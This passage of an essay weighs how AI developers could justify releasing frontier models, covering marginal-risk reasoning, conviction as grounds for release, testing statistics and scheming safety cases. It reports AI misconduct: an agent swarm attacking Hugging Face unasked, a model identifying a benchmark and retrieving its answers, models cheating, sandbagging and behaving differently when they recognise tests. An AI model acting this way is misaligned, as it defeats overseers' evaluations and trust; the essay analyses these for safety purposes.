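If a company is likely to go ahead anyway, he would rather it publish an analysis of the size of the risk than try to prove the risk negligible. He thinks tests are more useful if a bad result would give outsiders clear evidence of danger, or if the results would help a company choose between safeguards. A test that could only strengthen a safety case has little use if the company would ignore a bad result.

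Greenblatt's figures are one researcher's judgements about a future level of AI, and a company might well produce a sound safety case for a weaker model or a narrower release. Even if a standard is hard to meet, failing it may still be unacceptable. Someone who holds the strict position could accept all of his forecasts and conclude that nobody should build such AI yet. The two sides disagree about whether one company's restraint would make the world safer or leave the most powerful AI to less careful people.

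### When every developer reasons this way

Greenblatt expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason as he does, which leads to the main objection to the comparative view. In the example, each of the five companies can truthfully say that holding back alone would lower the risk by no more than 0.05 percentage points. But if all five held back, the attackers would have no model to use and most of the 2 per cent risk would disappear. The five marginal risks add up to at most 0.25 points, so the comparative view holds no company responsible for the other 1.75.

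Risk can also build up over time, because each developer measures its release against a background that includes the risk from earlier ones. If twenty releases each add 0.09 points, each stays under the limit of 0.1, but together they add 1.8 points. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that some observers similarly feared that, under Anthropic's new policy, risk would rise gradually without ever reaching a level that sets off an alarm.

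Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. No single company can avoid those risks, but the companies could avoid many of them by acting together. Each company's forecast that its rivals will release anyway is also partly self-fulfilling, because the rivals are watching that company and forecasting the same thing.

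The view also faces a moral objection. If three people shoot a man at the same moment, all three have committed murder, even though he would still have died if any one of them had not fired. Greenblatt uses this comparison to explain how he counts the risk that a company imposes. If a company's AI has a 5 per cent chance of taking over, he counts the full 5 per cent, even if another company's AI would have taken over in all the same cases. By this count, the company in the example imposes a 2 per cent risk on other people whatever its rivals do.

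A defender of the comparative view can accept this and still think the company should release its model. The board controls only that model. If strangers will face almost the same risk either way, withholding it does little to protect them and denies them whatever good it would do. This is a fair answer if the company has already tried and failed to get its rivals to hold back with it, but a poor one if it never tried, because it is then partly responsible for their behaviour.

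Companies could try to avoid the 2 per cent risk by making conditional promises. If each promises to hold back as long as the others do, none has to fear losing its place. Anthropic's promises about competitors work roughly like this, but they are fragile. Its promise to match rivals' safeguards applies only if *all* the relevant competitors can make a strong argument for safety, so one company that cannot do so is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions are met. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers, which would require common limits that no company can set alone.

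A company that relies on marginal risk may be tempted to publish only the reassuring figure of 0.05 points. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to that risk. If all five companies did this, the public would see five reports of a 2 per cent danger and might well demand that somebody deal with it.

But publishing an estimate does not lower the risk, and the estimates may be hard to compare. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) summarises parts of its case in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers cannot combine such phrases with another company's to estimate the total risk. Anthropic also writes the report itself, and its policy requires a full outside review only in limited circumstances, such as when a report covers a model that can largely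 automate AI research and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk.

A fixed baseline would deal with the gradual build-up of risk. OpenAI already uses one to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The company compares how much the model would help a novice with how much the tools available in 2021 would, so later releases by rivals cannot make its own model look harmless. Meta's policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, defines danger by whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Under that test, a second model with the same dangerous ability might not count as dangerous.

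Companies could use a fixed baseline for the release decision too, by comparing each model with the world of 2021 instead of with what their rivals sell today. Twenty small additions to risk would then count as one large one. But the company in the example could no longer point to its four rivals. If the attackers could have done almost nothing with the tools of 2021, its model would add nearly the full 2 points and fail by about as much as it does under the absolute standard.

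## The view that strong conviction can stand in for justification

When a company releases a model without a high-confidence justification of its safety, its defenders can appeal to conviction in three ways. They can treat it as evidence, because the people who built the model know more about it than they can write down. They can treat it as permission, because someone has to decide even when the evidence is inconclusive. Or they can treat it as part of a strategy, because the company believes that the world is safer with careful people at the frontier and that it must release models to stay there. No frontier developer, however, claims that a firm enough belief entitles it to release a dangerous model. The companies publish risk reports, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed laws that would make outside testing compulsory.

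### Conviction as evidence

An engineer who has trained a dozen models may sense that a new one is sound, or that something is wrong with it, long before she can say why. A safety case contains only what the team can put into words, so some of what the company knows is left out. On this argument, a reviewer can learn some of it from the team's conviction.

How much an outsider should learn from it depends on how often the team would feel equally sure about a dangerous model. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 1 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. The team feels sure about 95 in every 100 safe models, but it would also feel sure about 60 in every 100 dangerous ones. Once the team declares itself sure, the chance of danger becomes

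(0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 per cent. That is an improvement, but a modest one. To bring the chance down to 0.1 per cent, the team would have to be so discerning that it felt sure about only nine in every 100 dangerous models.

An outsider can estimate these rates only by comparing the team's predictions about earlier models with how those models turned out, not from how strongly the team feels. For the worst dangers there is hardly any such record, because the feared events have not happened.

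Developers' unwritten knowledge of a model can also count against releasing it. The staff who told Axios that control was falling behind capability are working on the same models as their more confident colleagues. A company that asks outsiders to trust its builders' instincts can't consult only the optimistic builders. Amodei has claimed no special insight of this kind. In 2024 he told TIME, for its article *Inside Anthropic*, that the dangers of AI were "an empirical question", which the company meant to answer by building and studying powerful systems.

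A developer may include an expert's judgement in its safety case, provided that others can check her track record. This can reduce the amount of other evidence the developer needs, but it does not change the limit on risk. An engineer's unexplained confidence should count only if she has such a record, but her unexplained worry gives the board a reason to investigate even if she has none, because the developer bears the burden of proof.

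### Clifford's shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was never very well built and has often needed repairs. The owner has doubts about the ship and considers an expensive overhaul. Then he reminds himself that it has come through many storms, puts his trust in Providence, and stops suspecting the builders of dishonesty. By the time the ship sails, he is sincerely convinced that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

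Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity does not excuse him, because he came to his belief by stifling doubts he could have investigated. Even if the ship had arrived safely and made many more voyages, Clifford would find him just as guilty. Hansson's engineer, who left the bridge unreinforced, was lucky in the same way.

A developer might object that the shipowner's mistake was to send the ship, and that he was free to believe what he liked about it. Clifford partly agrees. Someone who cannot help believing something can still choose what to do about it, so the strength of his conviction does not release him from the duty to investigate. This part of the essay bears most directly on release, because a chief executive who is certain that a model is safe can still have it tested by people who are less sure, just as a pilot who is certain that her aircraft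 is in order can still go through the checklist.

Clifford also thinks that nobody who already holds a strong belief, or even wants to hold it, can investigate the matter as fairly as a person in real doubt. If he is right, a company whose staff are convinced of its mission is badly placed to review its own safety case, however honest they are. He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Few people live by so strict a rule, but the case against the shipowner doesn't depend on it, because he put other people's lives at risk when he could have had the ship inspected.

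Clifford writes that we often have a duty to act on probabilities, without waiting for certainty, because acting and watching the results gives us evidence that may justify a belief later. A developer could cite this to support a small, closely watched release, but its argument would then rest on an estimate of the odds, which other people can ask to see, and not on its own certainty.

### James's conditions

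The American philosopher William James answered Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896), a lecture in defence of religious faith. He argued that thinkers have two separate duties, to believe what is true and to avoid error, and that Clifford cared only about the second. James compared him to a general who tells his soldiers that it is better never to fight than to risk a wound. Someone who refuses to believe until the evidence is complete also takes a risk, because he may miss a true belief.

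James did not permit people to believe whatever they please. His permission covers a choice between two beliefs only if it meets these conditions:

- It is **live**, meaning that both beliefs strike the person as real possibilities.
- It is **forced**, meaning that there is no way to avoid choosing. A choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because a person can stay at home.
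- It is **momentous**. James's example is an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole, which may never come again. A choice is trivial if the opportunity is not unique, if little is at stake, or if the person can reverse the decision later.
- Evidence and reasoning cannot settle it.

When a choice meets all four conditions, James says, our "passional nature" (our hopes, fears and loyalties) may and must decide. He argues that leaving the question open is also a decision made from feeling and carries the same risk of missing the truth.

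Suppose the board in the weapon example tries to rely on this. The choice is live, because the board takes seriously both the possibility that the model is safe enough and the possibility that it is not. The choice is also forced in one sense. According to a Princeton University page on *The Will to Believe*, a choice between doing something now and not doing it now is always forced, because declining is choosing not to do it now. But the board can hold the model back for two months while the testers finish, without believing that the model is dangerous.

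Releasing the model is usually the more momentous option, because the company can still release a model it has delayed, but cannot undo a release. Delay can also be momentous, as when an epidemic makes the vaccine model urgent or when the company would lose a lead over rivals that it could not regain. A board that wants to use James's argument has to show that its case is one of these exceptions.

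The board will find the condition about evidence hardest to meet. On questions about the physical world, James largely sided with Clifford. He wrote that such facts "are what they are quite independently of us", and that we are seldom so hurried that we must risk believing a theory too early. Whether a model can help a novice build a weapon is such a question. Further tests would partly answer it, so a company that has not run them cannot claim that evidence can't settle it.

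A developer may reply that the evidence could take decades to gather. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, says the same of research on AI risk and how to reduce it, and recommends that companies meanwhile try out safety practices that are "under-explained and under-justified" and improve them as they learn. This is sensible advice for a safety policy, which a company can quickly rewrite if it proves flawed. It does not apply to releasing a dangerous model, because some of the harm would be irreversible. Karnofsky was defending early attempts to manage risk, and a developer that used his argument to excuse taking more risk would be reversing its purpose.

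### Whether the permission covers other people's risks

James was defending a person's right to stake his own life on a belief. In the lecture he speaks of believing "at our own risk" and says that his stake in the question entitles him to choose which risk to run. The preface to *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* sums up his message as a person's right to indulge "his personal faith at his personal risk". James would bear the loss himself if he were wrong about God, whereas the emigrants drown when Clifford's shipowner is wrong. James and Clifford disagree less here than their reputations suggest, since James could defend the owner's right to sail on the ship himself without defending his decision to send the emigrants.

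A defender of the company could point out that in the same preface James also praises the courage of commanders such as Nelson and Washington, whose decisions put thousands of other people in danger. The company's board is in a similar position. It cannot limit the risk to its own members, because its decision affects strangers whether or not it releases the model.

This is a good objection to the idea that James's argument doesn't apply when a second person is involved. But James praises the two commanders for showing courage only after they had "taken everything into account that might tell against their success" and had done all they could to limit the disaster if they lost. That is close to what a safety case requires. Their sailors and soldiers also knew they were at war. The farmer who has never used a chatbot hasn't joined anything, and the board's hopes give her no reason to accept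 the danger. If the board has to choose for her, it owes her its best estimate of the harm on each side.

James's argument therefore supports the directors' freedom to believe in their model, and perhaps to test it where only they would suffer if it failed. It does not weaken the requirement to justify a release that endangers others. The board still has to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, but it can compare that risk with a limit set in advance and does not need to feel certain.

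### The Race to the Top

Anthropic's leaders offer a different kind of reason, based on the company's effect on the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he helped found a company that builds a technology he considers dangerous. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, so a careful company can reduce the risk from other companies' models as well as its own.

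Amodei uses the phrase "Race to the Top" for the way Anthropic's practices can influence the rest of the industry. When Anthropic publishes a safety technique, other companies can adopt it. Good practices attract talented staff, which pushes competitors to match them. Detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. Amodei says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave the example of research into the inner workings of models, which Anthropic funded and published for about four years while it had no commercial value.

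William James's lecture "The Will to Believe" supports cooperation between AI companies better than it supports any claim about a model's safety. James thought that some facts come about only if people first believe in them. In his example, a few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers because each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If the passengers all trusted one another to resist, nobody would try to rob trains. Cooperation between AI companies may work in the same way, since a company that expects its rivals to match its safeguards has more reason to adopt them. But trust between companies doesn't change what an attacker can do with a finished model.

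The strategy also has a drawback, which Amodei acknowledges. It works best for the leading company, and a leading company speeds up the whole field. In November 2026, METR's researchers, whom Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

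### Anthropic's promise to stop

Amodei gives three reasons against pausing AI development altogether. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The promise depends on the very general belief that safe AI is possible. An engineer may be right that a river can be bridged safely even if the bridge she has just built is about to fall. In the same way, Anthropic could discover that one of its models was dangerous and still hold that belief. The promise would not then apply, and whether the company withheld the model would depend on its other policies.

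It is also hard to say what evidence would change such a belief. A failed safeguard may only show that the company needs a better one. The most useful guide is what has already changed Amodei's mind about speed, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, names two developments. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He concluded only that companies should slow down, so any evidence that would make him stop must be worse than this or of a different kind.

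The promise would mean more if Anthropic described the trigger in advance. It could say, for example, that it would stop if two generations of models in a row learned to evade the monitoring meant to contain them. Outsiders could then see whether that had happened.

Amodei's use of "we" makes Anthropic the judge, including of how long the current delay in training lasts. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports his promise that the company will wait longer if, come January, its own work on safety and security still falls short in its eyes. Outside evaluators now work inside the company, and in the September essay he asks them to check its practices, report incidents and help assess its models. Their work may influence what Anthropic believes, but they do not decide when it stops.

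The company has a great deal to lose by stopping. It raised 81 billion dollars when it listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the essay appeared. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses an advanced new model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. He says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting on its successor at once. These facts don't make the promise insincere, but Clifford's shipowner also sincerely believed his ship was safe when he wanted to avoid the expense of repairs.

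### Zvi's criticism and Amodei's answers

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised Anthropic for dropping its pledge to pause, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why Amodei would notice and stop if it couldn't, and asks for "a much better safety case". He also doubts that competing at the frontier leads anywhere good, because Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as a race to be careful. He considers even Anthropic's standard of care "woefully inadequate".

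Amodei answers some of this in the essay. He says that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind, and adds in a footnote that the strategy still works from second place, though less powerfully. He says that risks never fall to exactly zero but that the right choices can make them very small. He also points to the company's record of often giving up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

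The record is the best of these answers, because other people can check it. According to Global News, the latest delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Zvi agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not. The remark about zero risk is a weak objection, because a developer can justify a model's safety without showing that the risk is zero. If the risk is "very small", the company can say how small and give its reasons. Zvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he has doubts about stronger ones, for which a good record with weaker models is less of a guide.

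### OpenAI's statement of belief

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published one by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes their "core belief" that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control of the future. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that they consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Like Amodei, they are confident in the mission but promise to give it up under certain conditions.

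They come closer than Amodei's promise does to accepting that developers must justify the safety of their models. They propose requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. As evidence that OpenAI means it, they mention that the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

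Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company did not. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they accept that applying their criteria will take some judgement. Until someone fills these gaps, OpenAI will exercise that judgement about its own models, as Anthropic does about its promise.

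### From a careful company to a particular release

Suppose everything Amodei hopes is true, and Anthropic's existence lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8. The company now has a new model whose release would raise the chance to 9 per cent. If it released the model, Anthropic could truthfully say that the world is safer than it would be without the company, but the world would be safer still if the company withheld the model.

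To justify the release on strategic grounds, the company would have to show that withholding this model would reduce its influence enough to raise the risk by more than a point. Like any claim about marginal risk, this requires evidence about rivals, which belief in the mission cannot provide.

Some of Amodei's own remarks suggest that the loss of influence might be small. If the strategy works from second place, Anthropic can fall behind for a while and still pursue it. The company also survived the occasions he cites when it gave up revenue or a lead for the mission. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished its first Claude model and chose not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME estimated that withholding the model probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but also reported that many people concerned with AI safety trusted Amodei more because of it.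 The decision seems to have strengthened the reputation that the Race to the Top depends on, although Anthropic was then a start-up of about 50 people with far less to lose.

The strategic argument explains why people who fear AI would build it, and why they might release a model before they can justify doing so, but it does not remove the requirement to justify the release. To use it to argue for a lower standard, a company would have to produce evidence about what would be lost if it held back, and outsiders would have to be able to check that evidence too.

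## Whether the safety of a frontier model can be justified to high confidence

If no developer can show with high confidence that a powerful model is safe, requiring developers to justify safety effectively bans them from releasing such models. Some supporters of the strict position would accept that, while Greenblatt expects companies to go ahead anyway. Both sides need to know what a developer can prove. Most of the evidence developers offer comes from tests.

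### What a clean test result can prove

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations. If testers hold *n* conversations, each picked at random from those that real users would have, the chance that none of them goes wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p* the solution is very close to

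*p* = 3/*n*

If testers see no failures in n conversations, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, they would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. So 1,000 conversations without a failure support a limit of only three in 1,000, and it takes about 30,000 to support a limit of one in 10,000. If one conversation goes wrong, the developer needs about 47,000 in all to support that same limit. If the developer retrains the model to remove the fault, it has a different model and, strictly speaking, must start counting again.

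A company can easily run 30,000 automated conversations. But in the weapon example, the chance of a catastrophe has to stay below one in 10,000 for the whole year. If the public holds ten million conversations that year, and any of them could lead to the attack, the chance per conversation has to stay below one in 100 billion. Showing this by testing alone would take 300 billion conversations without a failure, 30,000 times as many as the public will hold.

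Developers can get round this problem by dividing the danger into steps. Suppose an attacker has to defeat three safeguards, and each stops all 75 attacks that testers try on it. By the 3/*n* rule, each lets through at most one attack in 25. If the safeguards fail independently, all three fail at most once in 15,625 attacks, and the developer has shown this with only 225 trials. But safeguards often share a weakness. If an attack that defeats the first has a 50% chance of defeating the second, and one that defeats both has a 50% chance of defeating the third, all three could fail as often as once in 100 attacks. The developer's case therefore depends on the safeguards being independent, which the 225 trials did not test.

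Aircraft makers face the same arithmetic. Proving by flight alone that a control system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years in the air for a single aircraft. They rely instead on the way engineers write the software. Levy and Perl describe the industry's standard, DO-178, under which developers must keep a traceable record of the software's whole development. They report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified this way. (In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software did what its specification required, and the specification was dangerous.)

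Frontier models are neural networks, and nobody can trace a neural network's answers back to written requirements like these. Mathematical proofs of how a network will behave become unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons, and frontier models are far larger. Levy and Perl instead propose a statistical method, in which an authority sets the acceptable failure rate and a testing tool estimates an upper bound on the true rate. On aviation networks of about 300 neurons, small enough to check exactly, the tool's estimates were within 1 per cent of the right answer. The method covers random errors but not deliberate attacks, which are the whole danger in the weapon example.

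### Trials that do not resemble real use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. Suppose the testers hold 30,000 clean conversations, but one real conversation in 1,000 is of a kind they never thought to try, and the model fails in half of those. Its true failure rate is one in 2,000, five times the limit of one in 10,000 that the tests seemed to support. A fair sample of the same size would have included about 30 such conversations and exposed the fault.

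Attackers make it even harder to get a fair sample of conversations. They look for conversations in which the model fails, and once they find one, they can repeat it and share it. A fault that would occur once in a million ordinary conversations may occur every day after someone posts instructions for triggering it online.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers, describes a way to simulate a model's deployment and compares the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave better predictions than a forecast based on the previous model's record in eight of 11 comparisons, and better predictions than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all four comparisons.

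This is good evidence that a developer can predict common faults. The 3/*n* rule still applies to rare faults, so a simulation of 100,000 conversations can't rule out one that appears once in a million.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a perfect sample of conversations is not enough if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model, while taking a web research test called BrowseComp, inferred from the style of the questions that they came from a test. The model worked out which test it was, then found the answers and used them.

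*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to show how badly a developer can be misled when a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. The model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, below a limit of 10 per cent. If the test itself suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25 per cent. More runs would not reveal the difference, because they would also be tests. Similarly, 30,000 clean trials put a limit on how often a model fails in tests, but that limit applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there.

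Figures from 2026 show how often models recognise tests:

- Anthropic examined its models' internal workings and found signs of recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from a standard programming test and 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding. In real conversations, Vishwarupe and colleagues report, the figure was under 1 per cent.
- OpenAI compared six models in a safety test and in similar real work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.
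- Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to recognise the test and let this shape a real choice in 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audits. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent, as a contributor to the web forum LessWrong notes (cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

These figures are not directly comparable because they come from different methods. The rate also depends on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models in its experiments very rarely mentioned being tested, but treats this as a minimum because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 described rates of recognition as "significant, and not always verbalized".

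Training may be making the problem worse. OpenAI found that over the course of one training stage, o3 and later models reasoned more about how a task would be graded or supervised. The increase appeared in safety tests, ability tests and games.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in openly published reasoning models and found at most a small effect on their answers. Other experiments found larger effects. A model took more covert actions when researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, suppressed its reasoning about its situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small test, which peralice calls very tentative,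 in which one added line told Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark. The model's rate of cheating fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 per cent to 53 per cent.

OpenAI's comparison found the opposite effect. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They did especially badly when they misjudged the test's purpose. Models respected the warning 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that they should, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they matched test cases with real ones only roughly.

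A result like this can help a developer. If a model is known to behave worse in tests than in use, its failure rate in tests is a safe overestimate of its failure rate in use, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept claims about safety on that basis. But OpenAI learned the direction of the effect from records of real use, which an unreleased model does not have. The change between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also suggests that what is true of one version may not hold for the next. This is why cheema wants Anthropic to publish how often its models recognise a test, and how much and in which direction that changes their behaviour.

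*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise the tests. If a developer's own tests find no fault in such a model, the developer still cannot use that result to justify a release with high confidence.

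### Google DeepMind's safety case and its reviewers

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. This argument avoids the harder task of showing that the model has no hidden aims, since a model that cannot scheme successfully does not pose this danger, whatever its aims are.

The DeepMind team argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the setting in which it is running. They also argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked one or the other. They based the first claim on earlier research and their own analysis of possible threats, and the second on the model's poor results on stand-in tasks.

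*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of that case that took about four person-months. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases that aims at "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of the people who wrote the case.

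The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found problems with the claim itself. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above one billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few researchers or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search and Android. It was unclear whether the case covered the model alone or the model with added tools and memory. The case might also not stay valid for long, because DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack.

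The reviewers then looked for defeaters. The first part of the argument assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. They cited two accidents as evidence against this. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost over 460 million dollars. In both cases a single bad change got past the normal checks, even though nobody was hiding anything.

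The CrowdStrike example seriously weakens DeepMind's assumption. Knight Capital is less persuasive because its losses fall short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that it was writing about deliberate harm, and both incidents were mistakes. But if ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous mistake, it could presumably also miss a disastrous change that someone made on purpose, so a safety case needs evidence that this oversight works.

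On the second part of the argument, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the dangerous abilities than if it had them. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. The case did not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The reviewers doubted that behavioural tests alone could ever give enough assurance for so serious a decision.

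DeepMind's team had itself listed some defeaters and called them important, but expected the case to hold for the near future. The team did not say how large the remaining risks were or why they were acceptable. The reviewers concluded that the case had "important gaps and shortcomings", and that with so many defeaters unanswered they could not judge how much confidence the case deserved.

They also praised it as clearer than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and blamed the gaps on the state of the field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in any decision or written it only as research. Their verdict is therefore not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous or that Google acted carelessly. But a skilled team chose what should be the easiest kind of argument to make, about a model that newer ones have long surpassed, and the argument still fell well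 short of high confidence.

### Cases written after the model is finished

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that part of the trouble is how AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case. In most proposals, a developer trains a model, tests it and then argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and firing birds into an engine before approval is one of many steps that confirm those decisions worked. For a frontier model, the equivalent decisions would include which dangerous material to leave out of the training data and whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

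If they are right, a company with a finished model may be unable to justify releasing it no matter how long it tests, because the missing evidence concerns choices it made, or never considered, a year earlier. The requirement to justify safety would then affect developers well before they decide on release. OpenAI has moved toward this by calling for safety documentation before certain training runs continue.

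The York researchers also object to cases that present evidence for a claim without an argument connecting the two. One published template links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Suppose the evidence is that a model failed 40 hacking exercises. A reader still needs to know why those exercises represent the attacks that matter, and why a model that fails them would also fail with better tools. A defeater is most likely to break these steps, so a case that omits them looks stronger than it is.

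Without proper risk management, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely endorses a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues do not accuse AI researchers of intending this, and they find the researchers' testing rigorous. But they see the same worry in Greenblatt's complaint that a safety case encourages its writers to argue for safety when they should be collecting evidence about risk.

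The critique mainly covers published research, much of it openly experimental, and companies may keep fuller records in private. It does not treat safety cases for AI as hopeless, since it sketches a better approach, but it does weaken one common argument for optimism. AI researchers often point out that safety cases have worked in nuclear power and aviation. That record is little evidence that they will work for AI if developers borrow the name and leave out most of the method.

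### Whether the person who decides understands the case

A sound safety case can still fail if the person who approves it does not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that this is becoming more likely. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Companies now work under more time pressure, and AI can produce documents that read well but that no human has thought through.

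One proposal is for decision-makers to sign a personal statement that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement covers the decision itself, why they have framed it as they have, the system in its setting, and the argument for safety. The signer must show that they can explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

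In the weapon example, a reviewer might ask a board member how the hobbyist's program for managing long projects would affect the safety case. A board member who has read only the summary would probably not see which step the program invalidates.

A second document explains what decision-makers need to understand. Its writers must check that the argument is coherent, supported by evidence and consistent with other knowledge. They must also identify its simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the purpose. For example, a case may treat a model's abilities as fixed for a year. This is never exactly true, but it may be accurate enough for a limited trial with 50 customers and far too inaccurate for a public release.

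Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write its code. They found that asking what people understood led them to change both the system and the safety argument. They also devised tests for decision-makers but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unknown whether a busy executive would agree to take them or could pass.

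The strict position requires reasons that others can check, but it does not ensure that the person deciding has understood them. The tests, if they worked, would fix that, but they would not strengthen the evidence. A director might understand a case perfectly and see that it fails. The paper also suggests that it may be useful to discover that nobody can understand a very advanced system.

### Words and numbers in developers' reports

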